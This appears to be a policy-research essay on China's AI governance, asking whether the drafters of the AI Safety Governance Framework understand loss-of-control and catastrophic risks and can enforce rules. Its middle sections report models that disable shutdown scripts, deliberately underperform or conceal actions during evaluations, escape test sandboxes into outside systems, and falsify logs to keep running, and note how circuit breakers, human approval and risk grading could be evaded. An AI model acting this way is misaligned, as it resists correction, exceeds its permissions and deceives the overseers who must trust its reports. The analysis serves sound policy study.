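# Do the writers of China's AI safety guidelines understand the risks, and can they enforce useful rules?

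## The question, and who issues AI rules in China

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through ministry rules, technical standards and voluntary guidelines. Caixin, in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), reported on 4 November 2026 that the country still had no unified national AI law, a day after a planning official promised to speed up work on one. The binding rules deal mostly with online content, data and labelling. The guidelines cover a wider range of subjects, and the best known, the AI Safety Governance Framework, includes AI systems that escape human control. Companies have no legal duty to follow it.

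This mismatch raises a question that came up in a 2023 forum exchange. Do the people who draft these documents understand the risks they write about, and do they have the power to enforce useful rules? A useful rule is one that would lower the chance of harm if developers obeyed it. The answers to the two parts can differ. A committee could copy a paragraph about runaway AI from a foreign report without understanding it, while an engineer who does understand it may work for an institute that cannot fine anybody. Both situations produce weak rules, so we can infer little about the drafters from a weak rule alone.

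### The risks, and the word anquan

Loss of control (失控) means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a model under test might break out of its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it, copy itself to rented servers and keep running after its developer has shut down the original. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls that cover parts of this scenario. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists AI with high success rates at escaping sandboxes and replicating itself among the exports the draft would ban. But the ministries put these abilities under cybersecurity, next to writing malicious code, so they may be more worried about people using such AI as a weapon than about AI acting on its own. Chinese writers also use 失控 for much smaller failures, such as a car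 skidding, so readers have to infer the meaning from context.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. For example, a coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. An engineer can notice this and restore them, so nobody has lost control of the system. The danger grows when a system with unintended aims is also capable enough to hide what it does or resist correction.

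Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. For example, a model could guide a small group through making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. That model may be entirely obedient, in which case the harm comes from its users. An official can therefore take catastrophic risk seriously, and write sensible rules against weapons misuse, without having any view about misalignment.

China's AI rules are harder to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, points out this double meaning in the "algorithm security self-assessment" that developers must complete and in a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. The same word appears in the Chinese terms for cybersecurity and national security. English readers tend to associate "AI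 safety" with misaligned machines and "AI security" with hackers and censors, but the Chinese author may have meant either or both.

A practical way to tell what a writer means by "safety" is to look at which harm they attach to it. When the commerce ministry defended its export proposal, its spokesperson spoke of "safety and controllability" and of keeping AI under human control, as quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The spokesperson went on to cite the danger of non-state actors or malicious entities misusing AI against infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The statement is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the ministry was thinking about an AI that escapes its operators.

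### Who does what

Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) states that lawmaking takes place under Communist Party leadership. Xi sets the direction. As of 2023, Sheehan had found no sign that Xi managed AI rules in detail, as he had managed the crackdown on private tutoring, but no agency would contradict a wish Xi had expressed. Responsibility for AI is divided below him. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (mid-2026) reports that Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, has influence over the Party commission above the internet regulator, while Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning, innovation and the national science agenda. AI issues therefore reach the top leadership through two channels, one focused on information and security and the other on growth.

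Only the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and its Standing Committee can pass laws. A bill before the Standing Committee normally needs three readings, though one or two can be enough if there is broad consensus, and one in an emergency, so procedure alone hardly explains the wait for an AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in June 2023 that it would start preparing a draft, and Sheehan thought a text might appear that year or the next. The NPC included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a 2026 guide for lawyers, records no official draft. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and ratified an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) mentions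 no AI law among that day's votes.

The State Council issues its own regulations and supervises the ministries. It can amend or annul a ministry's rule, and it decides which rule applies when two ministries' rules conflict.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and AI services, leads on AI day to day. Providers must pass its filing process before launching a public chatbot. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, which suggests the agency was built to control information. According to Sheehan, the CAC drafts a rule, often with experts borrowed from think tanks attached to other ministries, and then brings those ministries in as co-signatories to win their support and their help with enforcement. He also cites an account of the CAC's first meetings with companies about their algorithms, where officials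 understood so little of the technical detail that the companies' staff resorted to metaphors. Those meetings took place in 2023 or earlier, and the agency has had time to hire and learn since.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes and regulates the industry and helps write technical standards. The Standing Committee removed MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, at the same November session. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under MIIT, and its specialists have worked closely with the CAC. CAICT can advise and test, but it does not regulate.

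The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, including the build-out of data centres. An NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, made the promise of faster legislation on 3 November. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report on the briefing, adds that he spoke of safety standards for the whole life of a model, and of developers disclosing safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To lighten the burden on companies, he also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which are trial zones where firms can experiment and correct mistakes. These promises have no published text, and they come from an agency whose main business is growth. The NDRC's involvement could mean that safety has a more powerful backer than before, or equally that officials focused on growth will write the rules.

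The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) funds research and led the early work on AI ethics. In 2021, a committee connected to it issued norms under which people should keep control of AI. MOST did not sign the CAC's first two algorithm rules, but it co-wrote the October export proposal.

The last body is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes AI safety standards. It issued the Framework together with China's national cyber-emergency centre, under CAC guidance. Under the standardization statute, Chinese standards committees consist of "relevant stakeholders", so employees of the companies that will have to meet a standard can help draft it.

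Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap". The institutions that know how to evaluate advanced models have no authority to order anything, and the agencies that do have it lack the specialists. It says no Chinese agency has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models, which are those among the most capable of their time. It finds a similar gap in Washington, so the problem is not unique to China and can arise even where people see the danger.

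### From law to guideline

A document's legal rank determines whether a developer can ignore it. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) sets out which penalties each kind of document may create. Standards have a separate statute, available in English as SESEC's *Standardization Law of People’s Republic of China* (2017).

| Document | Who issues it | What a breach can bring |
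|---|---|---|
| Law | The NPC or its Standing Committee | Any penalty, up to detention or criminal punishment |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Any administrative penalty except loss of personal freedom |
| Ministry rule (often titled "measures" or "provisions") | A ministry or an agency such as the CAC, alone or jointly | Penalties that a higher law or regulation already provides; where none exists, a warning, a notice of criticism or a capped fine |
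| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorizes | A ban on sale or supply, civil liability, and penalties under other laws |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standardization authority | No penalty as such; civil liability if a company declares that it follows the standard and then fails to meet it |
| Guideline | TC260, a ministry or another body | No penalty |

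Most of China's AI-specific regulation consists of ministry rules, including the 2023 measures on generative AI. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not use such rules to add to anyone's obligations unless a law, or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, gives it grounds. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that only two categories of State Council agency could originally issue these rules. The 2023 revision allowed other "bodies prescribed by law" to issue them too, but kept the limit on new obligations.

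If the CAC wanted to require every developer to test new models for the ability to copy themselves, it would need a basis in higher law. The obvious candidate is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature added in 2025 and which directs the state to support AI innovation while strengthening risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500 notes that the article contains no detailed duties but reads it as a foundation for later rules. How far it could support such a requirement is untested. The State Council, China's cabinet, could instead issue an order without a vote in the legislature, so the legal obstacle matters mainly if the CAC acts without the cabinet's support.

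State Council guidelines further limit fines. If a higher law already covers a violation but doesn't provide for a fine, ministries are not supposed to add one, according to Mondaq's *A plausible administrative effort to constrain the discretionary power*.

A mandatory standard is a more promising route for the drafters at TC260. The permitted grounds for one include protecting national security and protecting life and property, and both could plausibly justify a standard against loss of control. A mandatory standard from 2025 already specifies how companies must label AI-generated content. But a committee cannot make its own draft mandatory. A State Council department has to take charge of the proposal, and the State Council has to approve the standard or authorize someone else to do so.

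Recommended standards and guidelines have more influence than the table shows. Regulators often consult recommended standards when judging whether a company has complied with the law, according to Legal 500, so a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to meet them. A guideline can also offer companies a benefit. In November 2026 the National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, published draft opinions on data for AI. Companies that obey the law and take reasonable precautions over what their systems produce could cite this as grounds for lighter liability or none under the draft, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). Still, a developer willing to forgo such benefits can disregard a guideline without breaking any law.

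### Measuring understanding and power

It helps to separate four degrees of understanding. The lowest is naming a risk, as when "loss of control" appears in a list. The second is describing how the risk arises, for instance by explaining that a system trained to reach a goal may learn to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The third is ranking the risk against others, such as fraud or deepfakes. The highest is proposing a measure that would reduce it, such as testing for self-replication before release and stopping the release if the result is above a set limit. A committee can easily copy both names and measures from abroad, so a measure that fits the described mechanism is better evidence of understanding than the presence of either. A low ranking doesn't necessarily show poor understanding, since an official may understand a risk thoroughly and still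 sincerely judge it remote.

Power has four parts: legal authority, technical capacity (staff, computing power and access to the models), political backing, and a record of use. The record matters because an agency may hold a power for years without using it against the risk in question. An agency can also have some of these parts without the others. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market but, according to early accounts, had few people able to examine one, while CAICT has the examiners but no power to stop a release.

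Five explanations compete to account for weak rules on catastrophic risk and loss of control:

1. The drafters do not understand the risks. Their texts should then name dangers without explaining them, and propose measures that miss the point.
2. They understand, but give the risks low priority. Good technical passages would sit beside enforcement aimed almost wholly at other things, such as political content and fraud.
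3. They understand and want action, but have no authority. Firm proposals would turn up in guidelines and stall on the way to becoming binding.
4. Regulators have the authority but not the technical capacity to use it. Duties would exist on paper, and officials would check them by reading companies' own reports.
5. The leaders who hold the power put growth first. Drafts would lose their stricter clauses before adoption, and the AI law would keep slipping.

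Article 4 of the Legislation Law requires legislation to keep economic development as "the central task", but this is weak evidence for the growth-first explanation because the article covers every Chinese law, including those on water and Antarctica, and many of these laws are strict. Better evidence would be cases where a safety measure had a draft, a sponsor and a legal basis, and someone senior removed it for the sake of industry. Without such cases, it is hard to tell whether leaders put growth first or drafters never asked for much. Different explanations may also be true of different offices. A CAC official may not follow the technical argument, while a CAICT engineer follows it but has nobody to persuade.

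## What the written guidelines say about loss of control and catastrophe

The standards committee TC260 has issued an edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. All three editions classify AI risks and propose remedies, so comparing them shows what the drafters chose to add each year.

TC260 led the work on the first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), and the CAC arranged its release. CNCERT, the national cyber-emergency centre, organized the drafting of the second edition under CAC guidance, according to the official announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second edition acknowledges Alibaba, Huawei, universities and government-linked laboratories (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

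Under CAC guidance, TC260 again led work on the third edition, which came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of TC260's partners, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, counts 26 participating institutes, universities and companies. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) overstates the document's rank by crediting it to "the Chinese government".

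The Framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use the third version as a yardstick for companies. He added that companies that follow it may earn more trust from their users.

### How the warnings changed

In 2024, TC260 gave loss of control in the full sense one sentence near the end of its list of risks. It filed the risk under ethics and wrote that "in the future" AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It didn't explain why a system would do any of this. The mention of self-awareness suggests that the drafters were picturing a machine that becomes conscious, but the danger doesn't depend on that, because a program can block its own shutdown without being aware of anything.

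The second edition covered loss of control at greater length and added a remedy. Sheehan and Singer report that a new appendix on trustworthy AI listed human control first, and that the drafters proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the edition had brought existential risks into policy.

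By the third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), preventing loss of control had become part of one of the five governing principles, which requires that AI always remain under human control. The framework also promises timely action against risks to "human survival and development". In the 2024 edition, the same sentence covered only risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights.

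失控 can also refer to lesser failures, in which no AI system has escaped its operators, so we can't simply count how often it appears. In the second edition, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons means that dangerous information spreads to people who should not have it. In the third, the drafters apply the word to a single warehouse robot that malfunctions and sets off failures in the machines around it.

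The 2024 edition mentions self-replication but not self-improvement. In the preface to the third edition, TC260 warns of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency of this kind, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. This is a stronger claim than anything in the 2024 text because it describes the process as under way. However, TC260 asks only for attention and vigilance, and the preface proposes no measures to address the risk.

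The drafters understood the basic weapons risk from the start. TC260 warned in 2024 that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data and tracing what customers use AI systems for. Sheehan and Singer report that the second edition added a warning that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while composing its answer. One of the countermeasures was still to filter the training data, which would do little here because the model can find a dangerous document after training. The third edition also describes how someone with little technical skill could launch a complex cyberattack by giving instructions in plain language, or build a cyberweapon that operates and spreads by itself.

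The guidelines changed more in how they treat open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. In 2024 the drafters saw open-source technology mainly as a way to make China less dependent on foreign suppliers, though they also warned that a flaw in one base model could pass into every product built on it. In the second edition they added that open models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. They proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

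The third edition describes the problem more exactly, warning that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that a developer who later finds a flaw cannot repair every copy. In the same paragraph, the drafters criticize closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules. According to the television presenter in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a longer copy of Wen's interview, the edition also sets red lines for downloading and using open models. The warning about copies that nobody can recall is notable because China's leading developers publish so many open-weight models.

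The largest structural change in the third edition is a new section on agents, which had no entry in the 2024 edition. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs or sending messages, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. As groundwork, TC260 had produced a 90-page research report on agent safety, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarizes. Concordia AI, a safety research group that has joined TC260's AI safety working group, publishes the newsletter.

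The agent report groups 11 threats by what an agent does: perceive, plan, remember and act. Most are everyday engineering problems, such as data leaks, unauthorized tool use and errors that spread between systems. Two of the proposed measures would limit how much an agent can do on its own and let people intervene, which Concordia sees as showing some concern about loss of human control. TC260 also proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. The agent section of the third edition covers similar problems: misused permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. That edition's more alarming passages are under models and cybersecurity.

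### Models that deceive their testers

Section 2.1.1(d) of the third edition covers models that behave in ways people don't expect. TC260 writes that, to complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

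A box below this passage gives three examples, which the drafters credit to industry reports. Some models kept working after being ordered to shut down, for instance by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognized that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse at their tasks, or covered up what they had done, to get a better verdict. A third group used flaws in the test environment to break out of isolation and into real systems outside, in order to raise their test scores.

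The box names no model, company or study. Its last example closely resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lianhe Zaobao, *AI失控风险浮现*, 2026). If the drafters had that case in mind, they added the example within about two months of the incident.

These passages explain much more than the 2024 sentence did. They describe a model that breaks rules because they stand in the way of its task, without any malice or self-awareness. Elsewhere the drafters add that if developers do not align a model well enough during training, it fails to absorb the safety rules they tried to teach it. They apply the same reasoning to cyberattacks. An agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a computer system because the attack would help it finish, and in serious cases this could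 cause widespread damage without warning.

The 2024 guidelines listed uncontrollable AI as an ethical risk for the future. The 2026 guidelines list deception and unauthorized behaviour as "inherent" risks, alongside hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact) and hacking. This category treats them as faults of present technology that an engineer might test for. The broader possibility of AI escaping human control remains under "derivative" risks, which arise from AI's effects on society.

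### Risk grades and the life of an agent

Appendix 1 of the third edition sets out how to grade risks. The scale dates from the second edition, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists its five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A chatbot that recommends films to a few thousand people would rank low on all three criteria, while a capable agent that runs equipment across a national power grid would rank high. The third edition repeats these criteria. According to OhmyNews, it also keeps the five levels and adds detailed rules for each industry.

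The criteria suit products already in use much better than they suit the incidents in the drafters' own box. A model that breaks out of a laboratory during a test has no users and no industry yet, so two of the three criteria would barely apply to it. The third is its level of intelligence, which evaluators have to measure, and the drafters have just explained that some models deliberately perform badly in evaluations. A model that hides its abilities could therefore receive a lower grade and lighter safeguards. TC260 could correct for this by grading models before release on what they might do at their most capable, and by treating signs of deception as a reason to raise the grade.

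Sheehan and Singer found the second edition's grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The drafters expected regulators in each sector to adapt it. Ten days after that edition came out, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading.

Appendix 2 covers an agent from creation to retirement. OhmyNews compares the measures to how a company manages staff. Each agent receives its own identity and only the permissions it needs for its job. A person must approve high-risk operations. When the operator retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and stops any processes still running.

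Several of these measures address the dangers in section 2.1.1(d). An agent with few permissions can do less harm if it exceeds its task, and clearing leftover processes makes it harder for a retired agent to keep running. Human approval is weaker protection because it depends on the agent pausing to ask. An agent that gets around safeguards may skip that step unless the software prevents it from continuing without approval.

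The second edition's circuit breakers have a similar problem. The box in the third edition describes models that rewrite or disable the script meant to stop them. An emergency switch is a sensible safeguard, but it helps only if the model cannot reach it, for example because the switch cuts the power or network connection from a separate machine.

### Following one risk to its remedy

Commentators have twice welcomed the newest edition of the guidelines as the practical one. Geopolitechs called the first edition a declaration and the second an instruction manual. A year later, OhmyNews compared the first to a map and the second to the map's legend, and called the third the manual. A manual should tell a developer what to do, at what point and by when. We can check whether the guidelines do that for one risk, that a model behaves differently when someone is testing it.

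The 2024 edition does not describe this risk. The nearest entry is uncontrollable AI. The remedy, listed in a table at the end, is efficient emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors. Three other measures in that edition are also relevant.

| Measure in the 2024 edition | Threshold | Responsible party | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency controls | None; covers AI in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure | Developers, service providers and users | None |
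| Safety tests | None | Developers | "Regularly" |
| Registration of powerful systems | "A certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, with no figure | An unspecified "we" | None |
| Reports of incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities | None; covers those detected in operation | Service providers | "Promptly" |

Safety tests come closest to addressing the problem, but a deceptive model would defeat them. TC260 asked developers to set clear objectives, use varied test data, run sandbox simulations and write detailed reports. A developer can do all of this conscientiously and still find no problems if the model recognizes the sandbox and behaves well there.

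In 2026 the drafters describe the risk well and recognize that it threatens the validity of safety evaluations, so they could propose a better remedy. Testers could disguise an evaluation as ordinary use, compare the model's behaviour with its behaviour after release, and hold back or withdraw the model if the difference exceeds a set limit. TC260 places its countermeasures for models in section 3.1 and its advice to developers in section 5.1. The agent measures in Appendix 2 limit what a deceptive agent can do, but they don't detect the deception.

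The principles in the Framework's third edition include some of what a manual needs. TC260 wants developers, service providers and users each to have clear responsibilities. To guard against loss of control, it calls for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This is a general principle, so it does not specify who should run the monitoring, which result should trigger a warning or when the system should be ready. The lack of a deadline matters less than it would in a law, since the Framework is voluntary.

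Only later documents could make these measures binding, and there is some precedent for this. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect, according to Sheehan and Singer. But labelling serves the CAC's long-standing concern with online content, so its quick progress is little evidence of how a test for deception would fare. AI Safety in China notes that a September 2025 TC260 guide on responding to AI incidents does not explicitly cover frontier risks. The planned mandatory standard for agents, mentioned in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, could give some of these measures legal force.

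### Innovation first

The opening passage of the third edition calls innovation and development "the first task". It also says that China should actively study consensus rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This is a modest commitment, since a country can study rules for years without adopting any. The 2024 edition already gave innovation this priority in much the same words, but the mention of catastrophic risk was added later.

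The guidelines also list foreign export controls as a safety risk. Section 2.1.4(c) says that certain countries use technological monopolies and export restrictions to disrupt the global supply of chips, software, tools and services. TC260 had included a nearly identical clause in 2024, though OhmyNews calls this one the most notable in the third edition. Appendix 3 includes respect for national sovereignty, and a right not to be forced to take sides, among the principles of trustworthy AI. These entries fit the broad sense of *anquan*, since a country that cannot buy chips has a security problem even if no AI system has malfunctioned.

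This breadth makes it hard to tell what the drafters consider most urgent. The second edition covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer treat the Party's ranking of them as an open question. The third lists supply disruption, biased algorithms and models that deceive evaluators together as inherent risks. A committee can add a risk to a list this long without dropping another. The grading system could force a choice among these risks if TC260 said which grade it would assign to a model that resists shutdown, and what the model's developer must then do.

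### How much understanding the texts show

The 2024 edition mostly reaches the first degree of understanding, naming the risk. It lists frightening behaviours without explaining their causes, and its remedy for them is so general that it would apply equally well to a power cut. It is better on weapons, explaining how AI lowers the barrier for non-experts and proposing measures that partly fit the risk.

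The third edition clearly reaches the second degree, describing how the risk arises. Section 2.1.1(d) and its box show an understanding that a model can become dangerous simply by pursuing its task, and that evaluators can't take its test results at face value. It is therefore hard to blame weak Chinese rules on ignorance of the risks, at least among the people who wrote this edition.

The evidence for the third degree, ranking the risks, is thin. The drafters call agents' loss of control a prominent risk, but they do not say whether it matters more than fraud or political content. The evidence for the fourth, proposing measures that would work, is mixed. Limiting permissions addresses a danger the drafters describe. But filtering training data does not cover material a model gets through retrieval, and grading by intelligence relies on tests that a model may manipulate. These gaps could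 mean that the people who wrote the remedies did not follow the descriptions of the risks. They could also reflect the state of the science, since developers elsewhere also have no reliable way to detect a model that hides its abilities.

The drafters may still have borrowed an accurate description from abroad. They credit the examples in the box to industry reports. Because 26 organizations were involved, we can't tell who wrote the passage, who argued for it or whether the CAC officials who guided the work thought much about it.

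Chinese researchers had produced findings similar to the foreign ones before the third edition came out, so the drafters did not have to rely on work from abroad. AI Safety in China describes a study in which researchers from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten advanced models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something harmful. Eight of them misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep operating. A team around Yang Min, a computer science dean at Fudan University, found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misconduct as legitimate behaviour. The existence of this research does not prove that the drafters used it or shared the researchers' concern.

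The drafters may also have been writing partly for foreign readers. The third edition includes an English translation, and PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman cited the document a day after its release, when journalists asked about AI dangers. A warning about recursive self-improvement helps China present itself as a responsible power whether or not any official believes it. Sheehan and Singer considered whether the second edition was meant for foreign readers and concluded that its main audience was domestic. They pointed out that the CAC released it at an annual Chinese cybersecurity event, although a United Nations meeting was only a week away, and that the first edition had already led to Chinese standards. Their first argument also applies to the third edition, which came out at the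 same annual event.

Even a document for domestic use shows what a group could agree to publish, which may be more or less than its members believe. Speeches and signed articles are better evidence of belief because one person is responsible for each.

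## What leaders, regulators and their advisers say about the risks

### What the leaders mean by control

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) said that AI must stay "always under human control". Near the end he added that countries should keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control (失控) specific to AI. Xi had raised the danger before the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in January, but he was speaking of future technologies in general.

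What he meant is less clear. Chinese policymakers have long asked for "controllable" (可控) AI, and Arcesati notes that this can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. 失控 ("loss of control") is narrower but still imprecise. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the word in Chinese writing on AI. It gives two senses: a machine no longer working according to its rules or people's wishes, and people losing the ability to operate and manage it.

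Xi's words fit either sense. He mentions human control in the same sentence as abuse and malicious use, and he gives no example of a system acting against its operators. Arcesati takes his reference to "inherent and secondary risks" as one hint that he had faulty models in mind. TC260's Framework sorts risks into much the same two groups, and specialists were using both terms before the speech. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a guide for Chinese companies published in January by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has a section on each. Staff write speeches like this one, so the phrase is better evidence of what the leadership approved, and perhaps of whom the speechwriters consulted, than of what Xi himself understands.

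Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders share the worry about misalignment. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal carried an essay that treated preserving people's own judgement and power as part of human control. By that standard, a society loses some control when its officials approve whatever a machine recommends, even if the machine obeys every command.

Safety was the second of Xi's four points, after innovation and open-source technology. His specific promises were all about aid to other countries: 5,000 training places, regional AI centres, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He attached no number, agency or deadline to any safety measure. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group still sees a change, because earlier leaders' remarks tended to leave safety until last or mention it only as a formality.

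Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, had used similar language in June at the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian. According to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*, he said that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation. Li also spoke of lost jobs, security threats and ethical lapses, so he may have meant that society could fail to keep up with the technology, rather than that a single AI system could escape human control. The OECD's monitor generated this summary with AI, so it is poor evidence of exactly what he meant.

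Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious danger that people ignore. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that advocates an international agreement on advanced AI, quotes him in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In the quoted passage, Ding blames rivalry between states but doesn't describe what the AI might do, so his warning would cover a race that led to an uncontrolled system, a war or a wave of cyberattacks.

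### AI that escapes and AI that attacks

Lower-ranking officials have been more specific. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, the lead regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety boundaries and attack real systems outside. The wording is a Reuters paraphrase, carried by The Standard (2026), but Wang was clearly describing the danger in its strong sense, in which a model does something its developer did not ask for. Two weeks later, TC260 included a closely matching example in the third edition of its Framework.

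Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the CAC's magazine on 13 September. In *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Martin (2026) reports that Chen listed six major risks, starting with threats to China's political, institutional and ideological security. Chen wrote that hostile forces use generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of how quickly AI can now find and exploit software flaws, but he did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

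China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports more of the risks he listed, including foreign intelligence agencies that gather Chinese data with AI tools, Chinese users who enter sensitive material into foreign products, and algorithms that guide military strikes. In each case, people use AI for their own purposes or are careless with it. Neither account mentions an AI system that escapes its operators. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) likewise concludes that Chen sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and rivalry between states.

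Wang and Chen both discussed AI that breaks into computer systems, but their concerns call for different measures. If a foreign agency uses an obedient model to find holes in a Chinese power company's software, the company has to fix them, and testing Chinese models for deception would not help. If a Chinese developer's own model breaks out of its sandbox, the developer needs better tests and stronger containment. Chen proposed closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, research into chips and software, and a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. The platform's staff could also watch for escaping models if they were told to.

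The July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shows that the two concerns can overlap. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Chen could reasonably have called the incident a foreign attack, and Wang could reasonably have called it a loss of control. Chinese officials can therefore agree that such incidents are dangerous even if they disagree about the cause.

### The advisers disagree about emphasis

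Several prominent Chinese scientists have warned of extreme risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. At a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, warned in June 2025 that once large models are intelligent enough, they will deceive people. Both men help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

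In an essay summarized by AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cites scientists' warnings about misaligned superintelligence. He proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, subject to strict conditions. The proposal suits the danger well because it would give the power to stop a project to a body that outranks every ministry. Zhou led one of the two groups of scholars that have written model AI laws, but he concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law now.

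Other experts emphasize different risks. In a talk on AI safety at a cybersecurity conference in Chengdu in January 2026, Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said that the country that spreads AI through its economy most efficiently would win the AI competition (Ma Jun, 2026, *生成式AI加速演进，新挑战怎么防*). He saw lack of trust as the first obstacle to that spread. Ordinary users want to know whether AI is safe, power companies and banks want to know who is liable for its mistakes, and regulators need a way to measure the danger. He traced the problem to unavoidable flaws in the computing platforms beneath AI and to models' tendency to state falsehoods. He was addressing network security specialists, so his choice of topics doesn't prove that he dismisses extreme risks.

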